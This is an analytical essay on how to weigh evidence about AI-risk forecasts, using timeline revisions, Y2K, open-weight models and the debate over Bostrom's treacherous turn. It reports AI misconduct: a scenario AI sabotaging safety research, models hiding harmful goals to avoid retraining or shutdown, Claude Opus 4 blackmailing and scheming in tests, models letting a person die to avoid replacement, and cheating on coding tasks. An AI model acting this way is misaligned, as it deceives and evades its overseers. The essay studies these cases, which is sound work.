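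The group used several methods to choose new dates. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also returned to its old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new observation, which gave a median of February 2027. This earliest date deserves the least weight because those futures were rare in the model, and if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, keeping its most extreme runs does not fix it. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that it had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

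The direction of this revision seems right, but its size depends heavily on one company, one set of tests and an 80% figure that METR called a guess. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also complains that people should have made much of this update months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so he asks what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. If forecasters thought METR would probably confirm the companies' accounts, then by conservation of expected evidence they should have moved most of the way before the report appeared.

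Augenblick and Rabin's test can show whether Kokotajlo's estimates have swung too much. In mid-2026 a reader of AI Futures Project's blog noticed that he had lowered the chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. In November the authors' range for roughly the same event was 35% to 65%. If Kokotajlo chose the top of that range, his movement so far, the sum of his squared changes, is 0.02² + 0.42², or about 0.18. That is close to his initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19), but he would now be less certain than when he began. If the AI did not arrive and his estimate fell straight from 65% to zero, the total would reach 0.60, more than three times the expected amount. That would look bad but prove little, since a rational forecaster could have a total that high in up to 31% of cases.

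The AI Futures Project has been more willing than the peak oil revisers to replace its methods, and its dates have moved in both directions. It also published enough numbers for critics to find its mistakes. Its latest forecast puts its reputation at risk, because anyone can check by the end of 2027 whether companies still need human researchers.

### The step from capability to harm

None of these revisions tests whether superhuman AI would kill anyone. The gradings cover benchmark scores, revenue, data centres and similar quantities, so a score of 65% or 90% applies only to premise one. The catastrophe in the scenario also depends on the AI developing goals that conflict with people's, hiding them, and passing them on to its successors. Governments and companies must hand it more and more control, and robots must build an economy that no longer needs workers, before it releases a biological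 weapon in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals they chose for the AI.

The forecasters treat the date and the danger as separate questions. When a reader asked how the chance of doom had changed, one of them answered in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out. A shorter timeline can still raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare, and Lifland and colleagues argued in November that companies were not on track to align a superhuman researcher by 2027. That argument depends on evidence about alignment as well as speed.

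The scenario does contain a sign that people could check before 2030. In its version of 2027, staff at the leading company find evidence that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks the warning to the *New York Times*. If AI reaches the same level of ability and careful investigators find no such sabotage, the authors should lower their estimate of the danger. They should lower it more if the investigators would probably have caught any sabotage.

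## Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm: Y2K

Suppose a company caught its AI sabotaging safety research and stopped it, and no disaster followed. Worried people would say the company had prevented a disaster, while sceptics would say there had never been one to prevent. A forecast is *self-defeating* if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. To judge such a forecast afterwards, we have to work out what would have happened if people hadn't acted on it.

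The argument over Y2K produced a parable for each side. *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) describes an imaginary German town just before the year 1000, where people have seen a few rats in the town hall and fear many more. The town hires rat preventers, no rats appear at the turn of the century, and its leaders complain about the cost. In BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein compares the Y2K effort to a man selling tiger repellent in a London suburb, who boasts that no tiger has hurt any of his customers. The feared harm never happens in either story, but only the German townspeople had already seen the animal they feared.

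Let D be the claim that a disaster would have happened without precautions. A quiet outcome is certain if D is false, but depends on the precautions working if D is true. The likelihood ratio of a quiet outcome is therefore the chance that the precautions would work against a real danger. The table starts from a 50% probability of D.

| Chance that the precautions would stop a real disaster | Probability of D after a quiet outcome |
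|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

People who trusted the precautions learn almost nothing about the original danger when no disaster follows, while those who expected disaster despite the precautions should change their minds a lot. Both groups need other kinds of evidence to learn more about the danger, and plenty is available for Y2K.

### The fault and the forecasts

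Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that in 1992 Mary Bandar, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her record gave her year of birth as 88. Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, and so knew the problem from the inside but also had a professional interest in it.

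Computers fail all the time, but the Y2K bug could make a great many fail at once. In July 1998, the security engineer Ross Anderson gave Cambridge University unusually clear odds on how much disruption to expect, which he repeated in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999). He put the chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours, at about 5%. He gave 15% to lesser but still significant disruption, 60% to indirect effects from business failures abroad, and 20% to no measurable damage to the economy.

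Others were gloomier, especially about foreign countries. In January 1999 the consulting firm Gartner expected at least two-thirds of companies in China, Russia and several poorer Asian countries to suffer a "mission-critical failure", compared with half in Japan and 15% in the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*. A CIA official told Congress to expect "significant" failures in Russia, Ukraine, China and Indonesia, Computerworld reported. In September a US Senate committee forecast severe disruption to supply chains and listed Italy among the countries of concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

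Nobody knows how much the world spent on repairs. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, put private spending at about $200 billion.

### What people found, and what still broke

Many of the faults were real. In mid-1998 engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut down the reactor. When Chrysler tried the same thing at a car factory in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Thomas also reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire.

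These tests show that consultants didn't invent the problem, but they don't show that it would have caused a disaster. A reactor that shuts itself down is expensive but not deadly. Many devices also had no fault. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. Only 4% of those, or about three, had a problem.

The testing also greatly reduced estimates of the danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999 their estimate was 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The lower estimate undercut the most frightening forecasts, which depended on these chips stopping power stations and water supplies.

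The committee's report, published on 29 February 2000, listed hundreds of faults from around the world but found that none had caused serious disruption. Slot machines shut down in Delaware, and courts in South Korea summoned people to appear in 1900. The Pentagon lost its ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a botched repair. Some of the worst harm to individuals came in Britain, where software in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

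Such a list is hard to interpret. Finkelstein points out that nobody had measured how often systems failed in an ordinary month, so some of these failures might have happened anyway. The committee could not confirm that Y2K had caused each one. The list may also be incomplete, because organisations had little reason to publicise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the cooperation centre, although reliable news services had found many there.

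A few cases come closer to a controlled experiment. Some shops had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software, and banks charged those shops' customers more than once for the same purchase. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. Other users of the same software had installed the upgrades, so the repair probably made the difference, though it prevented only a nuisance in these cases.

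### Countries and firms that did little

If Y2K was a serious danger and repairs removed it, places that made fewer repairs should have suffered more. The economist John Quiggin uses this test to argue that most of the money spent on repairs was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) recounts that Italy's national coordinating body did not meet until February 1999 and that much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries also did little, and few of them had any trouble. Nextgov (1999) reported that Russia's defence ministry decided it had no time to check every line of its code.

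Quiggin also thinks people could have known this by mid-1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then, so their accounting systems were already handling the new date. Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. He argues for a policy he calls "fix on failure", in which organisations would have repaired their few critical systems thoroughly and dealt with the rest only if they failed.

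The argument from 1999 is strong against forecasts of collapse but weaker against forecasts of a few serious failures. If the world had been due for thirty critical failures, about ten should have occurred in 1999, and the chance of seeing none that year would have been less than one in 10,000. If it had been due for only three, that chance would have been about 35%.

Defenders of the repairs have four main explanations for why less-prepared places did well.

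| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs spread through shared software and global companies | Suppliers issued upgrades to all their customers, and multinationals fixed their foreign plants | If suppliers did the work, many customers did not need large programmes of their own |
| Late starters caught up cheaply | Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and later only a few pennies | Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait too |
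| Less-prepared countries depended less on computers | In 1999 spending per telephone line was about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela | Computers were everywhere in Italy, and older systems should have been more vulnerable |
| Staff fixed faults quickly or worked by hand | Over 70% of companies in surveys had Y2K faults before the date, and the public noticed almost none | This is the policy Quiggin recommends |

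The second explanation is stronger than Quiggin acknowledges. Late starters could buy cheap tools only because others had paid to develop them, so not everyone could have waited. But this explanation justifies early work only by a few countries and large companies, not a full programme in every small business.

Italy also spent more on Y2K than its critics and admirers suggested. People often put the Italian government's spending at £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that this covered only the running costs of the coordinating body. The market research company IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone. So the comparison is between a country that spent heavily and Italy, which spent about half as much per telephone line.

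How much a quiet January should change our estimate of the danger depends on how well the country had prepared. Suppose someone starts with even odds that Y2K would have caused serious disruption without repairs. If the danger was real, the chance of a quiet January might have been 90% in a well-prepared country, 40% in a half-prepared one and 5% in a country that did nothing but was equally dependent on computers. A quiet January would then lower the estimate from 50% to 47% in the first case, 29% in the second and 5% in the third. These figures are invented, but they show why Italy's experience should count for much more than America's, though for less than it would have to for Quiggin's argument to hold.

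Anderson's evidence is harder for defenders to explain. He helped survey Cambridge's departments, institutes and colleges, which ran hospital equipment, hotels, laboratories and aircraft. Three weeks before the date, he reported that none of the faults found would have seriously harmed the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If a machine failed, staff could reset its clock, switch to paper or fit an ordinary door lock. However, his conclusion depends partly on other people's repairs, because manufacturers had supplied patches for all the major equipment that needed them.

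The Senate committee judged the spending necessary because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 made inaction look too dangerous. That is a reasonable defence of the early work on banks, power and air traffic control, but not of continuing to press small businesses to check everything after the estimates for embedded chips had fallen sharply. Neither the committee nor the cooperation centre was neutral, because both were judging their own work, and nor was Quiggin, who had written in 1999 that the bug might never bite.

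Y2K was probably a real fault that would have caused many expensive failures, and perhaps a few dangerous ones, but not the end of civilisation. It remains unclear how much of the money spent on it was wasted, though Quiggin says most of it was. Barton reported in New Zealand that IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion, which is about a fifth of IDC's $320 billion estimate of total spending.

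### Checking whether AI safeguards prevented anything

Y2K suggests four checks for anyone who claims that precautions prevented a disaster, and all of them apply to AI companies.

People who claim credit for preventing a disaster should be able to show the faults they fixed. Anthropic can do this for blackmail by its AI, since it published test results from before and after new training. But a fault found in a test may not matter much in practice. The cooperation centre complained that too few people asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready for 2000. It said the failure often meant only a wrong date in a report. A company that finds its AI misbehaving should likewise estimate what the AI could have done with the access it would have in real use.

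*The forecast should also have been conditional on inaction*. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, said that if nobody had done anything more after early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". A quiet January after two years of repairs does not refute that statement. The Senate committee's forecast of September 1999 is harder to defend on these grounds, because the committee made it a hundred days before the date, about countries it already knew were behind. It later admitted that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". Paul Ehrlich's forecast is harder still to defend, because he wrote that nothing could prevent a large rise in the death rate. His supporters cannot say that his warning prevented the rise without giving up his claim that nothing could.

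Forecasts about AI rarely say which precautions they assume. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might mean 20% with today's safeguards, or 20% if companies abandoned them. Giving both figures would show which one a year without catastrophe is evidence about. If the forecaster says 2% with safeguards and 20% without, a year without catastrophe while safeguards are in place is almost no evidence about the second figure.

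It also matters whether anyone said beforehand what success would look like. In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that electricity, telephones, banking and the main transport systems would keep working, but that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", as CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported. The cooperation centre had been predicting few serious disruptions since September. All three had therefore defined success before the event. But Quiggin also expected a quiet January, so the result could not show whether he or they were right about the original danger. He and they disagreed about what would happen in places that had done little to prepare.

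AI companies could make a more useful prediction by publishing how much difference they expect safeguards to make, then testing the same model with and without them. Otherwise they may take credit for preventing a danger that never existed. If METR is right that the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because their capabilities are limited, the lack of catastrophe so far is little evidence that the safeguards would work on a more capable model.

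Staged releases can provide evidence of this kind if the developer uses the delay to look for faults. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-2, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to organisations that could use it to secure their software. If early users find and repair serious weaknesses, a full release without incident looks more like prevention. If they search hard and find almost nothing, the developer was probably too cautious, though it may still have been right to check.

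### Open-weight models as a comparison

The remaining check is whether the unprepared fared worse. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a country that did little about Y2K is an *open-weight* model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can cheaply undo much of that training. The developer also can't monitor a downloaded copy, close a user's account or withdraw the model.

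People have done harm with open models. For example, offenders have used downloadable image generators to make sexual images of children, which hosted services try to block. But by late 2026, people had been downloading capable language models for more than three years, and nobody had traced a catastrophe to one.

This record is evidence against the claim that only company safeguards prevented models of that ability from causing catastrophe. Suppose that under this claim the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, while under a rival claim it is zero either way. If both claims start at 50%, three years without catastrophe from a safeguarded model lower the first claim's probability only to 49.2%. Three such years with an equally capable open model lower it to 42.2%, a drop about ten times as large. Sceptics are therefore right to cite open models, and people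 who credit safeguards for the lack of catastrophe so far need to explain why open models have not caused one.

One answer is that the best open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. Their record is therefore weak evidence about whether the most capable systems need safeguards, and worried people expect the danger to begin with those systems. The delay may also make open models safer. By the time an open model can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders may have used a closed model to repair many flaws of that kind, much as late starters on Y2K benefited from other countries' work. If so, an open release that causes no harm does not show that the developer of the first model with that ability could safely have released it without precautions.

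Comparing the amount of misuse is harder still. A company can search its records for people using its hosted model to commit fraud, but nobody keeps such records for copies running on private computers. Criminals may also choose a hosted model because it is better or easier to use, so more known cases would not show that its safeguards had failed. These problems matter less for catastrophes, because people would notice one even if they could not tell which model had helped cause it.

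Open models also have no equivalent of 1 January 2000, when much of the danger passed within hours. People can keep a downloaded model indefinitely and later give it better tools or further training. A quiet first year is therefore somewhat weaker evidence about what people could eventually do with the model than about how they used it that year.

The delay between closed and open models makes it possible to test a prediction of harm over a set period. A company that restricts a model because of a particular danger could say now how much harm it expects in the year after an equally capable open model appears. It should also say how much of that harm defenders could prevent in the meantime. If the year passes without the expected harm, even where defenders have done little, the company should lower its estimate of the danger at that level of ability.

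## Arguments that predict no warning before the catastrophe

A company can promise to lower its estimate of a danger after a year without visible harm only if it expected to see some by then. Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk imply that the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe, because AI systems would behave well while they are weak.

Bostrom gave this argument its usual form in *Superintelligence* and named it the *treacherous turn*. Suppose developers keep a new AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with harmless goals will pass, but so will one with harmful goals if it is clever enough to see that its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. It will act on those goals only once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom also imagined how the years before this would look to observers. Crude systems crash lorries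 and fire on civilians, better ones make fewer mistakes, and engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer. Each check supports that conclusion until an AI is strong enough to act on harmful goals.

The turn can happen without deceit. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and while it is weak, it does this best by being useful. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal never changed, so even if it had answered every question honestly at the earlier stage, it would have revealed no plot.

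Yudkowsky and Soares built their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around a similar division between the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals and the period after, when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the later one. In its 2024 communications strategy, their institute, MIRI, had already explained that it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI, partly because the abilities that worried it most can't really appear in a demonstration, and "by the time they can, it will be too late".

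### What a quiet period can still change

If a claim and its rival both predict years without incident, such years barely change the odds between them, so confidence in the claim has to rest on the starting estimate and the theory behind the claim.

But most people who worry about a treacherous turn also think AI might cause smaller, visible disasters before a large one. As an illustration, 100 equally likely worlds might include 80 in which AI never causes a catastrophe, 10 in which a catastrophe follows smaller visible disasters, and 10 in which it comes without warning. The total risk is then 20%. If a quiet period passes in which the smaller disasters had a 60% chance of appearing in the worlds that contain them, it rules out 6 of those worlds. Of the 94 left, 14 end in catastrophe, so the risk falls to about 15%. A longer quiet period that rules out 9 of the 10 worlds with warnings lowers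 the risk to 11/91, or about 12%. The risk can't fall below 10/90, or about 11%, however long the quiet lasts, because quiet doesn't rule out any of the worlds where catastrophe comes without warning.

The makeup of the risk changes more than its size. At the start, half of the risk came from catastrophes without warning. By the end of the longer quiet period, ten-elevenths does. Bayes' rule requires this shift, although to a sceptic it looks just like worried people retreating to a version of their claim that nobody can test. Unlike a retreat, a correct update also lowers the total risk. Someone who started at 20% and still says 20% after the longer quiet period has moved the probability lost by scenarios with warning to scenarios without it, which the evidence doesn't justify.

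### The complaint that the theory predicts nothing until the end

The fullest criticism of the no-warning argument is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most work. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with some support from the systems people can examine now, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. If a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they argue, nobody can test it in practice.

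Barnett and colleagues find very little such support in the book. Its main chapter on why AI would turn out hostile has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but almost no research on real models. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable ones friendly, and that the two have explained each surprise afterwards as something their theory always allowed. One example is the dispute over whether Yudkowsky and Soares once thought human values were hard to specify.

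The closest thing to an empirical case that Barnett and colleagues could find is a list of six items in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself. Several models chose to let a person die in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic abuse and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect if training gives AI alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful.

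Barnett and colleagues interpret the same six items as humanlike behaviour, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They also stress that such behaviour is rare in AI, as it is among people. Anthropic later explained the blackmail as Claude falling back on patterns from the human text it first learned from, which supports this interpretation. The last item fits less well, since few people would flatter a stranger into psychosis if they had nothing to gain.

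The human reading is less clearly reassuring. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out that a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, because their preferences would differ from other people's. Barnett and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should accept AI that is morally similar to them. This argument works against Yudkowsky and Soares, but not against someone who would be uneasy about both superintelligent humans and such AI.

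The list of six also shows that the theory is easier to test than either side admits. If misconduct by today's models counts in its favour, then by conservation of expected evidence good conduct has to count against it. Suppose a safety test turns up misconduct of this kind 30% of the time if the theory of alien drives is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A bad result triples the odds of the theory, and a clean one multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so it takes four or five clean results to cancel one bad one. These figures are invented, but Yudkowsky and Soares need estimates like them to weigh the test results, and they can't count the bad results in full while ignoring the clean ones.

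Arguments that predict no warning do offer a reason to discount good conduct. Developers repeatedly trained the models until they acted friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their underlying goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same suspicion could apply to anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They are right that the possibility of a plot is not evidence of one. But nobody retrains a colleague after each unkind act until the unkind acts stop, and we have long experience of what people who share cookies usually want. With AI, the training would have removed visible unkindness whether or not it also removed the cause.

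Duncan Sabien defends MIRI by saying that its central predictions about AI at today's level are coming true, citing unplanned drives, deception, hacking and goals that break down outside the conditions in which the AI learned them. Another commenter on the forum copy of the essay objects that researchers knew about some of this before MIRI existed. In 1998, two researchers reported that a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target had gone round in circles, because they had rewarded it for approaching the target but forgotten to penalise it for moving away. That weakens MIRI's claim to special insight, but it has less bearing on whether MIRI's theory is true, which depends on whether rival theories predicted the same behaviour. If MIRI's theory did predict visible trouble in weak systems, as Sabien's defence implies, then it is not purely a no-warning theory, and its supporters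 should have become less confident if no trouble had appeared.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children but also left them with other desires, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. *Gradient descent*, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing, since someone who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

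One reply in the forum discussion is that having access to every parameter does not give developers control over every parameter. They adjust the whole network through a fairly simple score and a simple rule for improving it, both of which would easily fit in a strand of DNA, and they choose the score largely by seeing what works. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, mentions a difference that this reply does not address, which is that no engineer could pause evolution, test the creatures so far and make changes.

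People made cars, aeroplanes and electricity safe by pausing, testing and changing them, and Barnett and colleagues expect the same approach to work for AI. OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it, though nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that AI will change abruptly from a tool people can switch off into a system that could wipe out humanity. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can observe its failures and survive them.

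Defenders of the book answer that humanity gets only one critical try, regardless of how early models behave or how quickly AI improves. However many earlier versions people fix, one system will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody will have tested the fixes on a system with that ability. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing in their online supplement that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Relying on earlier techniques would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it had passed its tests on Earth.

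If AI ever becomes that powerful, there must be a first such system, as the defenders say, but earlier fixes won't necessarily fail on it. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such an abrupt change, unless machine intelligence jumps at some threshold as human intelligence jumped past that of chimpanzees. Engineers also fairly often land spacecraft on Mars at the first attempt after tests on Earth, though they have lost many.

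How much we can learn from a record without warnings also depends on the width of the middle range, in which an AI is clever enough to plot but too weak to win. A scheming AI in this range may misjudge its chances and strike too early, or let something slip, and either would warn people. If each generation in this range has, for example, a 20% chance of giving itself away, a warning becomes more likely the more generations the range spans.

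| Generations that can plot but can't yet win | Chance that none gives itself away |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |

If only one generation of models falls in the middle range, the treacherous turn predicts no warning from it, but if ten generations do, the absence of a warning from any of them would be strong evidence that they were not plotting. So someone who expects slow progress through that range can't also say that a lack of warnings there would mean nothing. We do not know whether today's models have entered the range, and someone who thinks they have not will learn little from the lack of warnings so far.

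Kraus notes that the book's fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training. It then steals a copy of itself and later starts a pandemic. A real AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without going on to do either. Kraus found the story's setting unrealistic, since Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares told the story as an illustration, so it is a weak test, but they could make the next one stronger by naming the ability that Sable had and Claude still lacks.

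### Whether two rivals can be equally untestable

In a 2023 LessWrong discussion under the post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a user called 1a3orn wanted people worried about AI risk to offer doubters surprising predictions about something other than everyone's death. If an astronomer predicts an asteroid strike, we expect the astronomer to tell us where the asteroid will be in the sky before we move into bunkers. 1a3orn thought it would be a strange coincidence for a theory to predict the end of the world and nothing that comes before it.

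The main reply in the thread compared the situation to a dog in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog also predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. If it does, they were right against anyone who said the fire would go out, but that doesn't settle their disagreement with someone who agrees the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive. Similarly, forecasts of powerful AI have done well against people who thought it was impossible, which is a disagreement about premise one. The Riemann proof is strong evidence in that disagreement. But successful forecasts can't decide between two people who both expected powerful AI and disagree about premise two, whether it will kill anyone.

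Barnett and Kokotajlo later argued this more precisely in the comments on MIRI's communications strategy. Barnett wrote that anyone whose model is good enough to predict doom confidently should be able to use it to predict something new beforehand. Kokotajlo replied that no claim is unfalsifiable by itself. Calling a claim unfalsifiable only means that it and some rival claim make the same predictions for now, so the rival is just as unfalsifiable. On this view, critics who call a claim false because it is unfalsifiable are using an objection that applies equally to their own position.

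Martin Randall disagreed, using the example of the Second Coming. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he will never return, but a day without his return would not refute the claim that he will return some day. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects a return must give some small chance to its happening tomorrow, so each day without one counts slightly against their view.

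Both are right, since they mean different things by the word. The arithmetic of likelihood ratios supports Kokotajlo's point that an observation that can't move the odds towards one claim can't move them towards its rival either. Randall is right that the two possible observations differ enormously in force, since a catastrophe would refute the sceptics outright, while a day without one barely changes anyone's mind. People hope never to make the observation that would settle the question, and after an extinction nobody would be left to make it.

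### When "it cannot be tested yet" should lower confidence

The lack of a test does not make a claim less probable, since its denial lacks a test too, but it does limit the possible sources of confidence in the claim. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Someone who began at 20% would need evidence or argument with a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 800 to reach that figure. If the behaviour of existing systems has a ratio close to 1, almost all of the increase has to come from theoretical argument. Arguments about technologies that do not exist yet rarely deserve that much trust, because a convincing argument can still contain a mistake.

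The sceptics face the same problem. Moving from 20% to the sceptical forecasters' median of 0.12% requires a likelihood ratio of about 200 in the other direction, and quiet years can't provide that if the danger gives no warning. Many sceptics would say they never started near 20%, because many past predictions of the end of the world have failed. That is a legitimate starting point, but it depends on an untested judgement too, about which past predictions resemble this one.

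Yudkowsky's general defence of forecasts with no intermediate steps is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within the hour. Barnett replies that such predictions rest on long experience. Physicists have watched countless other atoms decay, but nobody has watched another civilisation build a superintelligence, so the atom example doesn't justify similar confidence about superintelligence.

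A claim deserves less confidence if its supporters made it untestable after it had failed. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the lack of early warning follows from how the danger is supposed to work, not from an attempt to rescue a failed prediction. But someone who predicted that the first capable systems would be openly defiant, saw them obey, and then adopted the treacherous turn should be less confident because their prediction failed. So should anyone who could name an earlier sign they expect but chooses not to. The same applies to a sceptic who said that AI would never deceive anyone and now says only that it will never kill everyone, since people can't check the new claim for a long time.

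### A case for scepticism from the record of 2023 to 2025

If the no-warning argument is only part of the risk claim, the other parts should have produced evidence by now. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) breaks the risk argument into a chain of steps that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi looks for evidence of these steps and finds no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness and no deadly misalignment that engineers can't fix. He concludes that, by Bayes' rule, we should be more sceptical about a near-term catastrophe.

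The sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion are much weaker evidence against it than El Louadi thinks. Good's explosion begins only once a machine can design machines better than people can, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close. Both Good's theory and its denial therefore predicted no explosion in those decades. The absence of an explosion by 2025 is evidence against forecasts of one by then, but Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date, and *AI 2027* forecast one for 2027.

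The evidence from recent progress also has problems. El Louadi presents a smooth curve of improving models as proof that AI has not begun to speed itself up. But he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power, using an existing law that relates computing power to performance, so it could not have shown a break from that law. He also argues that returns on research are falling, because yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But by 2025 the best models were already close to full marks, so they had few points left to gain.

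A year later, several of his findings are out of date.

| El Louadi's finding, November 2025 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does not drive its own improvement | Overtaken in part: AI now speeds up AI research, though people still direct it |
| Returns on research effort are falling | Overtaken: scores on FrontierMath went from under 2% to 94% in two years |
| AI shows no strategic awareness | Doubtful since the incidents of July 2026 |
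| No deadly misalignment has appeared | Still true |

The first row matters most, because El Louadi treats self-improvement as the foundation of the chain. METR's findings at Anthropic and the company's own figures both count against him on this point. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This falls short of Good's explosion, in which machines would no longer need human supervision. But a reader who became less worried in 2025 because no such feedback existed should now reverse that update.

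El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the power of a few companies. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real. The absence of deadly misalignment so far is evidence only against claims of extinction risk that predicted deaths by now.

### Whether survivors may count their survival

Extinction poses a further difficulty, which would remain even if the danger gave plenty of warning. No one can observe that humanity has died out, so survival is the only result anyone could record. It may therefore seem that people learn nothing from surviving.

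Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom worked out a version of this problem in 2010 for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and named it the *anthropic shadow*. Imagine 100 planets like Earth. On each there is a 50% chance of a giant impact during some past period, and an impact has a 90% chance of preventing anyone from being there today. Impacts hit 50 planets and leave 45 of them empty. Of the 55 planets that still have observers, only 5 have an impact in their past. Observers who took that record at face value would put the chance of an impact at 5/55, or 9%, when it was really 50%. If *P* is the true chance of the event and *Q* the chance that it removes all observers, then:

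chance of finding the event in your own past = *P* × (1 − *Q*) / (1 − *P* × *Q*)

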